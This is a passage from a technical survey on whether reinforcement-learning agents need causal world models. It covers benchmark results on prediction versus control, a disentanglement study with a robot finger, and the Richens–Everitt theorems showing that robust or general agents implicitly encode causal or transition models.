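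CausalWorld always follows the laws of physics, which limits the causal graphs it can offer. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two simpler environments in which the graph can vary. In the physics environment, heavier blocks can push lighter ones, and a block's shade, or its colour and shape, may indicate its weight. In the chemistry environment, the agent changes one object's colour, and the objects downstream of it in the graph then change colour at random, with probabilities that depend on their causes. The experimenter chooses the graph, for example a chain in which each object affects the next.

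The agent must reach a target arrangement of blocks or colours. Its actions are perfect interventions on single objects, which give it much more control than a gripper would.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

Ke and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with two kinds of structured model, graph neural networks and modular networks. Both structured models keep a separate encoding for each object. Graph neural networks model interactions between pairs of objects, while modular networks use directed links that can depend on several objects at once.

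Most of these models have no explicit graph, so Ke and colleagues evaluated them on prediction and control instead of comparing learned graphs with the true ones. The prediction score below is the share of tests in which the model's prediction was closer to the true outcome than to any other state in a large collection. The success rate is how often a planner using the model reached its goal. A random policy succeeded 22% of the time on goals one step away and almost never on goals ten steps away.

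| Physics task | Model | Prediction, 1 step | Success, 1 step | Prediction, 10 steps | Success, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks, shade shows weight | Modular | 99.7% | 28% | 52% | 1% |
| Three blocks, colour and shape show weight | Autoencoder | 99.2% | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| Three blocks, colour and shape show weight | Modular | 88% | 85% | 66% | 70% |
| Five blocks, colour and shape show weight | Modular | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 63% |

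In the first row, the model predicted one step ahead almost perfectly, but planning with it was hardly better than acting at random. In the middle two rows, the model with worse predictions reached distant goals almost four times as often.

The models in those two rows also had different training objectives. The autoencoder learned by reconstructing images, while the modular network learned to tell the true next state from wrong ones. An autoencoder trained with the modular network's objective reached 36% of the distant goals, so the objective explains part of the gap. The modular network's success also varied widely between training runs.

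Prediction scores can mislead. In an early version of the chemistry environment, they were nearly perfect, but planning was poor. Ke and colleagues had placed the objects at random in each episode, so a model could pick out the right state by remembering where the objects were, because almost no other state in the collection had the same layout. When they kept the positions the same across episodes, prediction scores fell sharply. They concluded that current models could not reliably infer even small causal graphs.

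The structured models' advantage varied. In the chemistry environment, the modular network reached 24% of goals ten steps away when the graph was a chain, and an autoencoder reached 23%. With a graph in which each object could affect at most one other, they reached 70% and 48%. These experiments are evidence that separate encodings with directed links can improve control. Nobody scored the models' graphs, so it is unknown whether the successful models had also found the right one.

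### Thousands of policies for a robot finger

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, measured how well the variables were separated as well as how well the agents performed. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They trained 240 autoencoders on simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. The pictures varied in seven quantities: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and two position coordinates. Half of the autoencoders received weak supervision that encourages them to encode each quantity in a separate coordinate of the representation.

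Träuble and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on them, either to touch the cube or to push it to a target. The policies saw only four of the eight cube colours the encoders had seen. The tests used the other four colours and colours the encoders had never seen, as well as a sphere instead of a cube, and a real robot.

In the reaching task, policies with better-separated encodings did slightly better on the four held-out colours. But these encodings also tended to contain more accurate information about the scene. Träuble and colleagues adjusted for this by predicting each policy's success from encodings of similar accuracy, and found that separation did not explain the remaining differences. With colours new to the encoder, separation was unrelated to success even before this adjustment.

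One possible reason is that an ordinary policy network mixes its inputs in the first layer, so receiving them separately doesn't help. Träuble and colleagues repeated all the training with a penalty that pushes first-layer weights towards zero, which encourages a policy to use fewer coordinates. Policies generalised better overall, but those with separated encodings still had no clear advantage.

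Another measure did predict success. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read the seven quantities from an encoding, using pictures of some colours, and tested it on pictures of others. Encoders that passed this test tended to produce policies that coped with the same kind of change. Training a reaching policy takes about a thousand times as much computation as the test, so the test is a practical way to choose an encoder. Of 50 policies chosen with a version of the test that used real pictures, about 80% brought the real finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube, without any training on the real robot.

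This is strong evidence that separating the variables has no general benefit when only appearance changes. The policies also received the joint angles directly, so the encoder mainly had to supply the cube's position and rotation. None of the simulated tests changed mass or friction. The study therefore leaves open whether separate variables help an agent relearn one mechanism, for example after someone fills the blue block with lead.

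Other experiments give more support to separating the variables. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes TED, a method that trains a classifier to tell whether two encodings come from consecutive frames. The classifier compares each coordinate on its own, which encourages the encoder to keep the coordinates independent. After a change of colours, agents with TED adapted faster than agents without it. On a cart-and-pole task, they beat an agent that had already trained on the test colours. But there is no agreed metric for separation when the true variables are correlated, so it is hard to tell whether better separation caused the improvement.

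The choice of coordinates can also matter because of how an agent learns. In the imitation experiments by de Haan and colleagues, rotating the state reduced the reward, but their method worked by including or excluding individual coordinates. A policy that can freely combine its inputs depends less on having each variable in its own coordinate.

Newer methods have not settled whether recovering causal variables improves agents. Do-JEPA often predicted the effects of actions better than its control model, but its planning success was the same. CSR adapted well to changed games, but its scores do not measure whether it found the true variables.

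### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from the opposite end. They assume an agent that already copes with many changes and work out what it must have learned. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by a causal graph without loops. The list includes every common cause, although the agent may observe only some of the variables.
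- The agent makes one decision to maximise a known utility, which is a score for the outcome. The decision can affect the utility directly, but not through the other variables that influence it.
- The best decision depends on how those variables are distributed.
- The agent knows what has changed and still decides well after every change in a large family. Each change alters variables by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting the red block's position or adding 2 cm to it. The family also includes random choices between such changes with known probabilities.

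For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the decisions are optimal, the model recovered from them is exact. If they are nearly optimal, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the utility the agent loses, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

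*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an intuition for the result. To control an outcome under any disturbance, an agent has to account for the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on up the causal graph.

The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent can bet that a blue block will reach its mark. The agent gains 1 if the block gets there, loses 1 if it doesn't, and gets 0 if it declines the bet. The blue block reaches the mark with probability 0.8 if the red block moves and 0.1 if it doesn't. An experimenter who knows neither probability can announce two kinds of change.

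| With probability q | Otherwise | Chance that the blue block reaches its mark | Value of q at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red block moves | Someone holds the blue block away from its mark | 0.8q | 0.625 |
| The red block stays still | Someone puts the blue block on its mark | 0.1q + (1 − q) | 0.556 |

A perfect agent switches its bet when the chance is exactly 0.5. From the first switching point, the experimenter calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, and from the second, 1 − 0.5/0.556 = 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so the red block affects the blue one. The experimenter can infer this causal arrow and both probabilities from the agent's bets, even though the agent never stated a prediction.

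If the agent may lose up to 0.1 on average through its decisions, it could switch at any q from 0.56 to 0.69 in the first case. The experimenter's estimate of 0.8 could then range from 0.73 to 0.89.

Betting satisfies the second premise because it does not move the blocks, but pushing violates it because it moves the blocks, which determine the reward. The premise therefore excludes most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, and show how to apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

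### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem, based on a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. It shows that a sufficiently general agent must learn an internal model of the world. The result bears on an old dispute in robotics, in which Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need such a model because an agent can consult the world itself.

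They assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that there are finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent receives goals of up to n steps that it must complete in order, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

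The agent's policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 if the agent can handle 11-step goals and 0.07 if it can handle 101-step goals. The relative error can be large for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent may never have learned them.

The method again relies on the agent's choices. Suppose a push sometimes moves a block, and the agent can aim to move it either at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it treats as easier. Its choice switches when k is close to the expected number of successful pushes, so a switch near 70 indicates that each push has a probability of about 0.7 of moving the block.

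Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect decisions by such agents can leave the transition probabilities completely undetermined, because an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

This theorem recovers a transition function, which contains less information than a causal graph. The two coin models have the same transition function, and so do two numberings of the same hundred states. A general agent may therefore predict the effect of each action exactly without representing the two blocks separately.

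### Why these theorems do not settle the method

Neither theorem requires the model to be explicit. In the betting example, the agent could use P and Q internally, or store only its switching points. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with enough access to the policy can calculate the model from it. The experimenter in the example started with named variables, because every announcement mentioned the red or blue block. An agent that learns from pixels does not start with a list of variables, and the theorem does not provide one.

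The theorems also hold for any training method, so an agent trained with ordinary rewards in a wide enough range of environments might acquire the necessary causal knowledge without a sparsity penalty, intervention labels or a graph learner. Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning, since robust agents need the causal knowledge it aims to provide. But the result does not establish that causal representation learning is the best way for agents to acquire that knowledge.

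However, reward alone isn't always enough. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For example, if the data show only that R and B are correlated, no method can produce an agent that handles changes to both, whether or not its network has explicit variables.

How much of the causal model an agent must learn depends on which changes it has to handle. The theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changes to every variable in the environment. They expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have learned only part of the model. The robot-finger policies are consistent with this. They handled new colours well, which required them to ignore colour but not to learn how a cube's mass affects its motion.

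### Agents without explicit causal variables

Some of the most successful world models do not try to find causal variables. Dreamer, by Hafner and others (2025), compresses observations into a learned state and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. With a single set of training settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, and it collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Kori and Russo note that nothing requires Dreamer's states to have a causal meaning.

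V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, predicts encodings of video. Meta trained it on a large collection of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms that picked up and placed objects in two laboratories, with no training data from either. These results make it hard to argue that agents generally need explicit causal variables for good control.

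Changed conditions are a harder test. In the comparison by Liu, Huang and colleagues, a video playing in the background hurt an earlier version of Dreamer far more than IFactor, which sorts state variables by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect reward. But DreamerPro also coped much better than Dreamer without sorting variables this way, so explicit structure was not the only way to reduce the effect of the video. The robot models that failed at new combinations of familiar packing steps show that a high success rate may not carry over to new conditions, but their failure is not evidence that a model with causal variables would have done better on the same task.

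Kori and Russo reply that predicting what comes next is a different ability from representing the mechanisms behind it, and that an agent needs to represent those mechanisms to reason about changes it has not experienced. They also acknowledge that even research on robust and general agents often treats a world model as little more than a transition function.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows one use of explicit variables. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Its framework represents the state as separate variables and each change in the environment as an intervention on the causal model. An agent can then evaluate a policy under a change described in advance. If it doesn't know which change has occurred, it can assign probabilities to both the possible changes and the possible states, and update them as it acts.

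Suppose an engineer tells the robot that the blue block on the table will be five times heavier tomorrow. A robot with a separate mechanism for that block could change one number and plan a harder push before touching it, but a robot whose network mixes everything together has no obvious place to enter the new mass. It might still adapt after a few pushes if it was trained on blocks of many different masses, and for some tasks that would be good enough.
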